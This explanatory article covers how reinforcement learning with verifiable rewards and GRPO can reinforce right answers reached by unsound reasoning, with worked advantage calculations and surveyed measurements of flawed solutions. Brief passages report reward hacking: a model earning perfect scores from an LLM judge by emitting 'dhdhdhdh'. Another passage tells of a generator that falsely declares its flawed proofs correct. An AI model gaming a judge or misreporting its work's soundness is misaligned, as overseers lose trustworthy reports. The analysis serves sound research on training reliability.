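# Teaching Language Models to Tell Sound Reasoning from Lucky Success

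## How reinforcement learning rewards right answers, and what counts as a lucky one

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that train a program by scoring the results of its actions and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A large language model acts by writing text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each position, it draws the next token from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. Training changes the numbers inside the model, which changes those probabilities.

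In reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older method, answers are scored by a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people will prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open models, replaced the reward model with a plain verification function and introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The function compares the model's answer with a known one, or checks that the text meets a stated constraint. The model receives an outcome reward, which depends only on the result: a fixed amount if it passes the check and 0 otherwise.

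The Chinese company DeepSeek made the method famous with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its first version, R1-Zero, earned reward only for a right final answer and for putting its reasoning between designated tags. Its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The developers chose not to score the content of the reasoning because they suspected that human ideas of good reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They had also seen reward hacking with neural judges, in which a model gains reward by exploiting faults in how the judge computes it.

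### One training step

The model first attempts the same task several times, and its attempts differ because it draws tokens at random. Each attempt, including both reasoning and answer, is called a rollout, and the reasoning before the answer is called the chain of thought. R1-Zero made 16 rollouts per question. A program then checks each final answer and assigns a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

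Next the algorithm works out each rollout's advantage, meaning how much better it scored than the comparison group. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. An earlier algorithm, proximal policy optimization, needed another network of about the model's own size to estimate what score to expect. GRPO lets the group's average do that job, and the saving in memory and computation helps to explain why *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) could call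 RLVR with GRPO the most popular way to train reasoning models.

Finally, the algorithm updates the model by raising the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowering it for tokens in rollouts with a negative one, with a limit on how far a single update may go. *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) states that every token position in a response shares the same advantage, so a brilliant line and a blunder in the same successful rollout both get +1.73. Working out which parts of an attempt caused its success or failure is called credit assignment. GRPO in this form assigns credit between rollouts but not within one.

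The formula has two consequences that matter for luck. First, if all 16 rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that this is true no matter how many of them were wrong. Second, rarer successes get larger advantages. A single right answer among 16 gets +3.87, more than twice what each of four would get. On a task far beyond the model's ability, that single right answer may well be a guess. Some later versions of the formula reduce this effect. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) lists one that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which would give the single success +0.94 and each of the four +0.75.

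### Sound reasoning and lucky success

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts a reasoning step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. A chain of valid steps can still leave out a step the conclusion needs, so Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, require a correct chain of thought to be complete as well as accurate. Reasoning is sound when its steps are valid and together suffice for the conclusion. Many decisions can't be proven correct this way, so for a choice under uncertainty, "sound" has to mean justified by what the chooser knew at the time. A lucky success is a good outcome reached by unsound reasoning.

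In algebra, a pupil can make two mistakes and still get the right answer. Asked to solve 10 − (x − 3) = 6, a careless pupil removes the bracket without changing the sign of the 3 and writes 10 − x − 3 = 6. The pupil then moves the −3 to the other side, again without changing its sign, and gets 10 − x = 6 − 3. This gives x = 7, which is correct because the two errors cancel.

The pupil's answer, 7, is correct, but only two sign errors that cancel each other led there. Either error alone would have given x = 1. A checker that compares only the final number gives full credit, so if the pupil were a language model, the update would make both errors more likely. Some problems trigger only one of them. On 10 − (7 − 3), for example, the first error gives 0 instead of 6.

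*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a real attempt by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open mathematics model, at a problem from AIME 2024. Alice picks a set A of positive integers, and Bob lists every finite set of positive integers whose largest member is in A. His list has 2024 entries, and the task is to find the sum of the numbers in A. Each number a in A contributes 2^(a−1) sets to the list. The model wrongly subtracted 1 from each of these counts to remove the empty set, which the counts never included. It then tried the numbers from 1 up to n for growing n, found that no n gave 2024, and settled on 1 to 10 anyway, which add up to 55. The correct set is 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11, which also adds up to 55.

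Soundness and success can thus come apart in both directions, which makes four cases. Suppose, with invented but convenient numbers, that a model makes 100 attempts at a task:

| | Success | Failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Unsound reasoning | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

One third of the 54 successes are lucky. Sound attempts can also fail, for instance when the model miscopies its result into the answer box or the checker rejects a correct answer in an unexpected format. If the 100 attempts formed a single GRPO group, every success would get +0.92 and every failure −1.08, regardless of the reasoning. The update would therefore wrongly encourage the 18 lucky attempts and discourage the 4 sound ones that failed. Even so, sound attempts succeed far more often here than unsound ones (90% against 30%), and Wen and colleagues proved that such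 a gap makes the average advantage higher for sound reasoning.

### Five things that people run together

The terms "spurious success", "false positive", "unfaithful reasoning" and "luck" cover at least five different problems, and a fix for one can be useless against another. Papers on this subject sometimes treat them all as one problem.

**An invalid step behind a right answer.** Ding and colleagues define a flawed positive as a response that reaches the correct answer through a chain of reasoning with at least one logically invalid step. By their count, 20% to 40% of the right answers from three models were flawed positives. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) likewise note in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model can earn rewards for final answers through "flawed logic or fortunate errors".

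Models that reason at length often make a mistake, notice it, and go back. In a much-quoted transcript from *DeepSeek-R1*, the model is solving an equation with nested roots by squaring when it stops, writes "Wait, wait", and starts again from the original equation. Read literally, the definition of a flawed positive would include any such attempt that contained a real mistake, even if the model later corrected it. The labels in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* would also count it as flawed, because they mark a chain as erroneous from its first error onward. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) offers a better rule. It counts a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake (error propagation), and as right if it corrects the mistake or takes a new, error-free approach (error cessation).

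Yang and colleagues tested three automatic step judges on two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. The best judge accepted as correct 98% of the solutions that contained no mistake, but only 88% of those that contained a mistake and its correction. For the weakest judge, the rates were 79% and 27%. A reward built on such judges would penalise models for correcting their own errors. It makes more sense to call a success lucky only if the answer still depends on the invalid step.

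Sometimes the checker accepts a wrong answer, so the score is good but the outcome is bad. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies this in MBPP, a collection of short programming tasks with about three tests each, by comparing it with an extended version that has roughly a hundred. A wrong program that passes the three tests passes them on every rollout, so the error is persistent and always in the program's favour. Better tests fix this without any need to examine the reasoning. The term "false positive" can be used in different ways, however. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in such checkers, defines it as a reward for an incorrect response, and notes that a right answer with flawed steps counts as one only if the reward is supposed to reflect valid reasoning. Two papers can therefore report very different rates of false positives from the same data and both be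 correct.

A model may write out a neat derivation but get its answer some other way. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested for this with Gemma-2-9B, a small open model. They took problems the model had solved correctly, corrupted one step of its written reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and had the model continue from there. On GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, the model followed the corrupted step to a wrong answer in only 3.9% of cases. In 94.5%, it reached the right answer without mentioning the error. On BIG-Bench Hard, which contains harder reasoning tasks, it followed the error 40.9% of the time.

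The 94.5% figure calls for some caution, because the split between errors silently bypassed and errors corrected changed a great deal when Jia and Mu reworded their instructions to the judging model, though the share of errors followed did not. Even so, a grader who finds every written step of an easy solution valid has learned little about how the model reached the answer. The written steps may also be flawed when the underlying computation is sound.

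**A bad bet that pays off.** The other four kinds of luck arise on tasks with a fixed right answer, but many decisions offer only better and worse odds. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, builds a set of artificial workplace tasks around such decisions. An agent has to export some data or send some invoices, and it can use either of two tools. The log of past runs gives success rates of 80% to 93% for one tool and 50% to 70% for the other, at the same cost. An agent that picks the worse tool for no reason and still gets its invoices out has been lucky, even though it made no false claims or invalid steps. The choice was bad because the log, which the agent could read beforehand, showed that the other tool succeeded more often. Judging the choice by whether the invoices went out is outcome bias, a habit that psychologists have documented in people.

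### Karpathy's complaint

In the October 2025 podcast interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, an AI researcher who was at OpenAI in its early years, told Dwarkesh Patel that "reinforcement learning is terrible," though he thought everything before it had been much worse. He described a model that makes a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem, three of which reach the correct answer. Training then raises the probability of every token in those three attempts, including the tokens in wrong steps. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw", because a minute of work produces only one number at the end, which the algorithm applies to the whole attempt.

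He added that a person would never learn like that, but would review a solution after finding it and work out which parts went well and which did not. "There's nothing in current LLMs that does this," he told Patel. He had seen papers that tried it, but none that convincingly showed it working at the scale of a leading laboratory.

The description of the mechanism is accurate, as the formula shows, but how much harm the mechanism does is harder to say. If a useless step turns up equally often in successes and failures, the pushes up and down roughly cancel over many rollouts, and the main loss is wasted computation. If a shortcut is invalid but raises the chance of a right answer, the pushes don't cancel, and training reinforces it. Karpathy's example is the mildest one available, and the pupil with two sign errors is a worse problem for outcome reward. When a solver goes down a wrong alley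 and then finds a right solution, an update that strengthens the detour also strengthens the recovery. R1-Zero learned to re-examine its work under a reward for answers and formatting alone.

The comparison with people is an empirical question, and people's reviews of their own decisions have well-known faults. The statement that nothing in current models does this refers to models as of October 2025.

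Patel then asked why training doesn't reward the individual steps. Karpathy replied that an automatic judge of partial solutions is usually another language model, and that a model in training will find answers that the judge wrongly scores highly. He recalled a run in which the scores suddenly became perfect. The solutions began sensibly but ended in "dhdhdhdh", a string that happened to get full marks from the judge. Adding the string to the judge's training data as an example of a bad answer fixes that fault, but the model can still find others.

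### Performing and monitoring

The review that Karpathy attributes to people is separate from solving the problem. Psychologists call it metacognitive monitoring, which means judging the quality of one's own thinking. In the table of 100 attempts, performance is the 54 right answers, and monitoring is the ability to pick out the 18 of them that rest on bad reasoning. A model could have either ability without much of the other. It might solve 95 tasks in 100 without knowing which of its solutions are sound, or solve 20 and know exactly which are.

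Outcome reward depends only on the final answer. Two rollouts that answer x = 7 get the same reward, even if one ends by admitting that its third step was a guess and the other by falsely claiming that every step is sound.

Shao and colleagues trained one model, the generator, to write mathematical proofs and another, the verifier, to find flaws in them, using experts' grades. When they prompted the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct, even when the verifier easily found the flaws. The generator could improve a proof once it had the verifier's criticism, though it did not reliably produce such criticism of its own work.

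## Working out when outcome reward favours sound reasoning

Wen and colleagues proved that GRPO favours sound reasoning on average if sound attempts succeed more often than unsound ones. The proof is short and shows where the result stops applying.

### The theorem

For a single task, let s be the share of the model's attempts that use sound reasoning, α the chance that a sound attempt reaches the right answer, and β the chance that an unsound one does. Wen and colleagues assume that α is greater than β, that the group of attempts contains both right and wrong answers, and that the group is large enough for its mean reward to match the model's true success rate.

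With rewards of 1 and 0, that success rate is

μ = sα + (1 − s)β

and the standard deviation of the rewards is σ = √(μ(1 − μ)). A sound attempt earns α on average, so its average advantage is (α − μ)/σ. An unsound attempt earns β on average and gets (β − μ)/σ. Substituting the expression for μ gives

sound: (1 − s)(α − β)/σ

unsound: −s(α − β)/σ

Because α exceeds β, sound attempts have a positive average advantage and unsound ones a negative one.

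In the invented table of 100 attempts, s = 0.4, α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, which makes μ = 0.54 and σ about 0.50. Sound attempts average +0.72 and unsound ones −0.48. Lucky successes get the same +0.92 as sound ones, so unsound attempts average lower only because 42 of the 60 failed.

On a task with a fixed answer, it is usually safe to assume that α exceeds β. If the steps are valid and sufficient to establish the conclusion, the conclusion is true, so a sound attempt fails only because of a copying error or a faulty checker. The clearest exception is a wrong answer key, which only unsound reasoning can match, so training discourages sound reasoning.

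However, the proof doesn't depend on what "sound" means, so it applies equally to any other property that correlates with success on the training tasks, including bad habits. Wen and colleagues replace "sound" with "long" to explain why R1-Zero's responses grew during training. If long chains of thought succeed more often than short ones, they get a positive average advantage.

### When a shortcut beats the average

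The theorem puts all unsound attempts into one class with one success rate. Suppose instead that 10 of the 60 unsound attempts use a shortcut, such as trying small whole numbers until one seems to fit, and that 7 of those 10 succeed. The other 50 then produce the remaining 11 lucky successes. The totals are unchanged, so β is still 0.3.

| Type of attempt | Attempts | Right | Success rate | Average advantage |
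|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 40 | 36 | 90% | +0.72 |
| Shortcut | 10 | 7 | 70% | +0.32 |
| Other unsound | 50 | 11 | 22% | −0.64 |

The shortcut is invalid, but it scores above the mean of 54%, so its average advantage is positive. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives replicator dynamics, a rule from evolutionary biology, for GRPO with a penalty for moving far from the old model. Under this rule, each type of attempt becomes more or less common in proportion to its average advantage.

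The shortcut grows until the mean passes 70%. With these numbers, it peaks at about 11% of attempts, when sound reasoning has risen from 40% to 63%. It then declines slowly, because its success rate is only 20 points below that of sound reasoning. A shortcut that worked 95% of the time would never decline and would eventually displace sound reasoning. If a shortcut worked exactly as often as sound reasoning, such as recalling a memorised answer and writing a faulty derivation around it, it would keep pace with sound reasoning indefinitely.

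Wen and colleagues expect β to fall during training as spurious routes to the answer disappear. Here it rises from 0.30 to about 0.37 at the shortcut's peak, and then towards 0.70. Training removes the unsound attempts that fail, so those that remain are harder to tell from sound reasoning by their results.

Wen and colleagues also conclude that the share of sound attempts rises steadily, but a positive average advantage is not enough to guarantee this. For plain GRPO without the penalty, Rad and colleagues derive a different rule, in which the push on each type is its average advantage multiplied by its current share. A type's share grows only if its push exceeds the share-weighted average of all the pushes.

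Suppose that 2% of attempts are sound, 60% use the shortcut and 38% are otherwise unsound, with the same success rates as before. Sound attempts have the largest average advantage, +0.76, but their push is only 0.015, compared with 0.214 for the shortcut. Because 0.015 is below the share-weighted average push of 0.042, sound reasoning becomes less common at first. It recovers only after the shortcut has displaced most of the otherwise unsound attempts. Both rules simplify a real network, in which different kinds of attempt share parameters, but they are enough to show that a common shortcut can hold back rare sound reasoning for a long time.

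### Guessable answers

The gap between α and β also depends on how easy it is to be right by accident. The following figures keep s at 0.4 and α at 0.9 and change only β.

| Kind of answer | β | Sound average | Unsound average | Lucky share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form, never guessed | 0 | +1.13 | −0.75 | 0% |
| Four options, random guess | 0.25 | +0.78 | −0.52 | 29% |
| Yes or no, random guess | 0.50 | +0.51 | −0.34 | 45% |
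| Yes or no, with a giveaway in the wording | 0.80 | +0.16 | −0.11 | 57% |

If β reached α, both averages would be zero, and only chance would change the share of sound reasoning.

Yes/no tasks pose a further problem, because GRPO compares attempts at the same task and β can differ sharply between tasks. Suppose the right answer is "yes" on 80% of a task set, and the model's only unsound habit is to answer "yes" without checking. Over the whole set, the habit is right 80% of the time, compared with 90% for sound reasoning. But on tasks whose answer is "yes", the habit is always right. Sound reasoning gets an average advantage of −0.31 on those tasks and +1.13 on the tasks whose answer is "no". The weighted average is −0.02, so in large groups GRPO does not reinforce sound reasoning, even though it is more accurate overall.

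The cause is the division by the standard deviation, which magnifies advantages on tasks where nearly all attempts get the same result. Without it, the overall average would be +0.06. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, measured the same effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with known solve rates. The division raised the share of training weight on the easiest and hardest problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. For yes/no tasks, the simplest remedy is to use equal numbers of tasks with each answer, which brings the average for sound reasoning to +0.41.

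### Small groups

Real groups often have only 8 or 16 rollouts, far fewer than the theorem assumes, but the averages keep the same signs. Advantages in a group always add up to zero, so the average gain for right answers is balanced by the average loss for wrong ones. A type of attempt therefore has a positive average advantage whenever its success rate is above the mean, even in a group of two. The averages do move closer to zero, with +0.72 and −0.48 becoming +0.67 and −0.45 in groups of eight.

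The more serious problem is that many groups give the model no training signal, or a misleading one. A group is called silent when all its advantages are zero, which happens with probability μ^G + (1 − μ)^G. Bay and Yearick put the silent share at 44% for groups of eight on Big-Math. The problem is worst on hard tasks. By their calculation, a task that the model solves half the time needs 11 rollouts to deliver 95% of the update that a very large group would give, and a task it solves 5% of the time needs 69.

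On hard tasks, the successes in a group may also all be lucky. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, derived the probability that a group produces an update without containing any example of a rare kind of correct solution:

(1 − τ)^G − (μ − τ)^G − (1 − μ)^G

where τ is the chance that a single attempt is of the rare kind. They had unusual correct solutions in mind, but the formula applies equally to sound successes among lucky ones. Suppose that 2% of attempts are sound, that α is still 0.9, and that unsound attempts succeed 10% of the time. Then τ = 0.018 and μ = 0.116. In groups of eight, the formula gives 49%, while 63% of groups produce any update at all. So in nearly four fifths of the groups that teach the model anything, every success is a lucky one. Sound reasoning still has an average advantage of about +1.8, but that average comes from a few groups with very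 large pushes. Plyusov and colleagues also show that an update can take probability away from correct solutions missing from the group, even when the overall chance of a right answer goes up.

Two proposed improvements to GRPO could make this worse. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, found that groups with mixed results give too little credit to right answers on hard tasks. Before division by the standard deviation, a right answer on a task with a 5% success rate should get a credit of 0.95, but a lone success in a group of eight gets 0.875. Their correction gives hard tasks more weight. Plyusov and colleagues instead reduce the weight of groups with many successes, which also shifts training toward hard tasks. With groups of eight, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's chance of solving a mathematics problem at least once in 256 tries from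 64.1% to 70.3%. But that score counts lucky answers, and luck can account for most of the successes on hard tasks. Giving these tasks more weight makes sense only if someone has checked how many of their successes come from sound reasoning.

### Noise and a wrong target

Karpathy's complaint to Patel about rewarding wrong alleys covers two different problems, which call for different remedies.

The first is the detour that has no bearing on the result. Bay and Yearick proved that GRPO's update on a task is the average direction that makes the right attempts more likely, minus the average direction that makes the wrong ones more likely, all multiplied by σ. A detour equally common in right and wrong attempts therefore cancels out. In Karpathy's example, with three right answers in a hundred, each success gets an advantage of +5.69 and each failure −0.18, so the successes total +17.1 and the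 failures −17.1.

The cancellation holds only on average. If half of all attempts contain the detour, then one time in eight all three successes contain it, and its total push in that group is about +8.5. Equally often, none of them contains it, and the push is about −8.5. This noise averages out over more attempts, but slowly. A useful step that raises the success rate from 54% to 56% has an average advantage of about +0.04, while a single advantage typically varies by about 1, so the signal is only as large as the noise after about 625 attempts containing the step. Rad and colleagues compare this effect of finite groups to genetic drift, the random changes in small populations that natural selection does not cause.

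When a shortcut works, outcome reward favours it on average, so the training target is wrong. The shortcut's average advantage of +0.32 is not sampling noise, and a hundred times as many attempts would only measure it more precisely. Correcting the target requires changing the reward, the tasks, the checker or the mix of answers. One such change is to penalise flawed positives.

The same distinction limits how far the reassuring result in *Rate or Fate?* applies. Rad and colleagues treat the reward check as an imperfect test of whether a solution is good, and define J as the rate at which good solutions pass minus the rate at which bad ones do. If "good" means sound, J is α − β. When J is positive, their model predicts that training ends at the same point as with a perfect check but takes longer, about twice as many steps when J = 0.5. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks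 with deliberately corrupted rewards, and accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But they corrupted the rewards at random, so no kind of bad solution passed more reliably than another, whereas a shortcut passes because of what it does. Even with an initial J of 0.6, a shortcut that passes 95% of the time would eventually win out.

Karpathy was right that outcome reward provides little information per attempt. A pass or fail carries at most one bit, and at a 3% success rate it carries about 0.19 bits on average, however long the attempt. But he was wrong to suggest that irrelevant detours become more likely merely because they appear in successes, since the failures that contain them make them less likely by the same amount on average. Detours that lower the chance of success become less likely overall. His remark that the method almost assumes every piece of a successful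 solution was right does fit shortcuts, because they produce too few failures to correct the mistake.

### What step-by-step rewards would change

A natural response is to reward each step, which is called process supervision. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked how much more data a learner needs if it sees only outcomes. In their model, every step has a true numerical reward, and outcome supervision reveals only the total. The learner fits a reward for each step so that the fitted totals match the observed ones, then trains on the fitted values. When it uses these to predict how well some new policy (a way of choosing steps) would score, the error is at most proportional to

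H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n)

where H is the number of steps, n the number of recorded attempts, |R| the number of candidate reward functions, and δ the accepted chance that the bound fails. C measures how much more often the new policy reaches any given situation and action than the recorded attempts did. The data needed therefore grows as a power of the number of steps and not exponentially.

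This is surprising, because a fitted reward could be far too high on one step and far too low on another and still give the right total. The proof relies on different attempts passing through the same situation. If the steps before that situation can vary independently of the steps after it, errors that cancel in one attempt won't cancel in another, where the total will be wrong.

The result depends on several assumptions:

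- The outcome is the sum of the true step rewards.
- The candidate reward functions include the true one.
- The recorded attempts cover every situation and action that the new policy will reach.
- The current situation contains everything that matters for what comes next, and different attempts can share it.

The last two conditions are harder to meet with language models. If each token is an action and the situation is all the text so far, two attempts rarely share a situation once they diverge. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that C then measures coverage over whole attempts and can be exponentially larger.

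The assumption that matters most for lucky successes is that step rewards add up to the outcome reward. The pupil who made two sign errors got the right answer, so the outcome reward is 1, but step rewards based on validity would not add up to 1. Step rewards in this theory divide up the credit for the outcome, so they can reduce noise but do not change the target.

A second theorem in the same work covers a common way to get step rewards without human graders, which is to run many completions from a partial solution and measure how much the latest step raised the chance of a right final answer. Jia and colleagues proved that rewarding this increase leads to the same best policy as rewarding the outcome itself. In the pupil's solution, correct algebra after the first sign error leads to x = 1, so the chance of reaching 7 is close to zero. The second sign error brings it close to one, so that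 error would earn the highest reward in the whole solution.

Learning from outcomes alone can also take far more attempts than learning from step rewards. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied learners that gather their own data. If one fixed set of data could cover everything the learner's policies might do, outcome rewards require only modestly more attempts than step rewards. But they also constructed two-step problems, described by d numbers, in which learning from outcomes alone takes a number of attempts exponential in d. With step rewards, the same problems take about d²/ε² attempts, where ε is the accepted shortfall from the best policy. All of this concerns how much noise slows learning. Step rewards can correct a wrong target only if they come from a judgement of validity that does not derive from the outcome.

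### Estimating α and β before training

A modest amount of labelling before training can show whether outcome reward is likely to favour sound reasoning on a given set of tasks.

1. Draw a sample of tasks across the range of difficulty and answer formats. Make at least 16 attempts at each with the model, prompt and sampling settings planned for training, and score them with the real checker.

2. Grade the reasoning of some right and some wrong attempts, without showing the grader which are which. Right answers alone can't yield α, because sound attempts that failed belong in the calculation. Suppose 54% of attempts are right, and graders find sound reasoning in 67% of the right ones and 9% of the wrong ones. Then s = 0.54 × 0.67 + 0.46 × 0.09 ≈ 0.40, α = 0.54 × 0.67 / 0.40 ≈ 0.9, and β = 0.54 × 0.33 / 0.60 ≈ 0.3.

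3. Compute the gap separately for each task, or at least for groups of similar tasks with the same answer. Pooling can reverse it. Suppose sound attempts succeed 90% of the time on easy tasks and 50% on hard ones, while unsound attempts manage 95% and 60%. If 80% of attempts are sound on the easy tasks and 20% on the hard ones, the pooled figures are 82% for sound reasoning and 67% for unsound, although unsound reasoning does better on both.

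4. Sort the unsound successes by method, then find every attempt that used each method, including the failures. A method that succeeds more often than the average attempt at the task will probably grow at first. One that matches or beats α will probably stay.

5. Allow for error. With 40 sound and 60 unsound attempts, the margin on a gap of 0.6 is about ±0.15, and wider if many attempts come from the same few tasks. Grading mistakes usually shrink the gap: a grader who mislabels one attempt in ten, regardless of outcome, would measure 0.47 in place of 0.6.

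6. Repeat the measurement during training, since β can rise as the shortcuts that work crowd out the ones that don't.

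## Counting how many right answers rest on unsound reasoning

The flawed share is the fraction of a model's right answers that rest on unsound reasoning. It was one third in the invented table of 100 attempts. Published measurements range from 14% to almost half, and much of that spread comes from differences in the choice of questions, the definition of a flaw and the quality of the judge.

### How to measure the flawed share

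The usual method is to sample solutions that reach the right answer, have a strong language model look for the first invalid step in each, and have people check some of the model's verdicts.

The people and the model judging the reasoning need the same definition of a flaw. Annotators for *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) counted a jump over an essential step as a flaw but could overlook minor errors that did not affect the answer. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) instead counted any false statement as a flaw, even if the answer did not depend on it, but did not count a missing proof. To count lucky successes, the judge should also record whether the answer still depends on the bad step.

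An accurate count needs a good judge. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 solutions to advanced competition problems, after people had labelled every step of each solution. Its main score, balanced F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of faulty steps caught and the share of good steps passed. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 73.7 because it missed more than a third of the faulty steps. Small judges tend instead to object to good steps. Ding and colleagues found that some flagged trivial matters such as unsimplified fractions.

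Yeadon and colleagues found that giving a judge the correct answer doesn't help it catch errors in solutions that reach that answer. When eight judge models were given the correct answer, they caught 30 percentage points more of the errors in solutions that ended wrongly. In solutions that ended correctly, they caught 8 points fewer, a change that could easily be chance. When seven of the judges received a wrong answer labelled as correct, the rate at which they flagged error-free solutions rose by 58 points. The team also closely reviewed 99 physics questions and found that 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible.

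The hand check should cover solutions the judge passed as well as those it flagged. Suppose a judge flags 300 of 1,000 right answers. Experts then read 100 of the flagged solutions and confirm a flaw in 80, and read 100 of the passed ones and find a flaw in 10. The estimated flawed share is

0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.31

with a margin of about ±5 points, most of it from the passed solutions. The same figures give the judge's error rates. It caught 77% of the flawed solutions (0.24 of 0.31) and wrongly flagged about 9% of the sound ones (0.06 of 0.69).

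A flag rate means little without those error rates. When a judge flags 30% of right answers, the true share that rest on unsound reasoning is 14% if the judge catches 90% of flawed solutions and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones. It is 40% if the judge catches 60% and wrongly flags 10%.

Experts disagree too. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first error. Estimates of the share of flawed solutions are therefore more reliable than judgments about where the flaws are, and at least two people should read each solution in the hand check.

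### What the measurements show

Ding and colleagues' range of 20% to 40% comes from three open models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-1.7B. The models attempted problems from DAPO-Math, a training set of math problems with whole-number answers. A fourth model, Qwen3-32B, judged the solutions, so the range depends on how reliable that judge was.

More capable models still produce flawed solutions. Yeadon and colleagues gave 79 hard physics questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, three leading models at the time. Of the models' 154 right answers, 24 (16%) came with at least one false statement. Physicists and language models labelled the solutions separately, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. The lead author decided the final label for 16 of the 24. The 16% probably overstates how often the models were right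 by luck, since it includes false statements that didn't harm the argument, although it also leaves out solutions whose only flaw was a missing proof.

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a harder test, made up of 32 questions that a small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never by sound reasoning. On these, the reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers (14%), 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25 (48%). These rates don't apply to ordinary questions, because the test questions were chosen for being easy to get right by bad reasoning. They do show that much stronger models can also answer such questions correctly by unsound reasoning.

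Training on outcomes does not obviously reduce the share of right answers that rest on flawed reasoning. When Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with outcome reward, its accuracy rose steadily while this share stayed near 30%. Yet in a separate analysis, they found that flawed solutions were most common on problems the model rarely solved and much less common on those it usually solved, so one might expect the share to fall as the model comes to solve more problems reliably.

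A change in the mix of right answers could explain why the share with flawed reasoning doesn't fall with training. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of right answers initially come from easy problems and 20% from hard ones, and that the reasoning is flawed in 20% of the easy group and 70% of the hard group. The overall flawed share is 30%. After training, the model solves more hard problems, so each group supplies half of the right answers, and the flawed shares have dropped to 10% and 50%. The overall share is still 30%, although reasoning has improved on both kinds of problem. Ding and colleagues' curve could equally reflect shortcuts that training never removes. Tracking the flawed share separately for each problem would distinguish these explanations.

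### Counting only sound successes

Pass@K is the chance that at least one of K attempts at a problem gets the right answer. Wen and colleagues defined a stricter version, CoT-Pass@K, in which an attempt counts only if its chain of thought is also valid and complete. If a model makes G attempts at a problem, of which c are right and d are both right and soundly reasoned, the estimates are

Pass@K = 1 − binom(G − c, K) / binom(G, K)

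CoT-Pass@K = 1 − binom(G − d, K) / binom(G, K)

where binom(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Averaging over problems gives the score. The two can differ a great deal. If 10 of 1,000 attempts are right but only 2 are sound, Pass@100 is 65% and CoT-Pass@100 is 19%.

Wen and colleagues wanted the new measure because of a dispute about what RLVR achieves. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared trained models with their base models. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts, K, grew. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model already contains all the correct reasoning paths, and that RLVR only makes the model find them in fewer attempts, while losing some of them.

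The weakness of this argument is that a large K rewards guessing. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picks one at random has a 64% chance of hitting the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries.

Wen and colleagues therefore compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR, and had an 8-billion-parameter model judge each chain of thought three times. The base model caught up on ordinary Pass@K, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The 2025 result is stronger because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on two easier sets, Math-500 and AMC23, and the trained model showed no gain on Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

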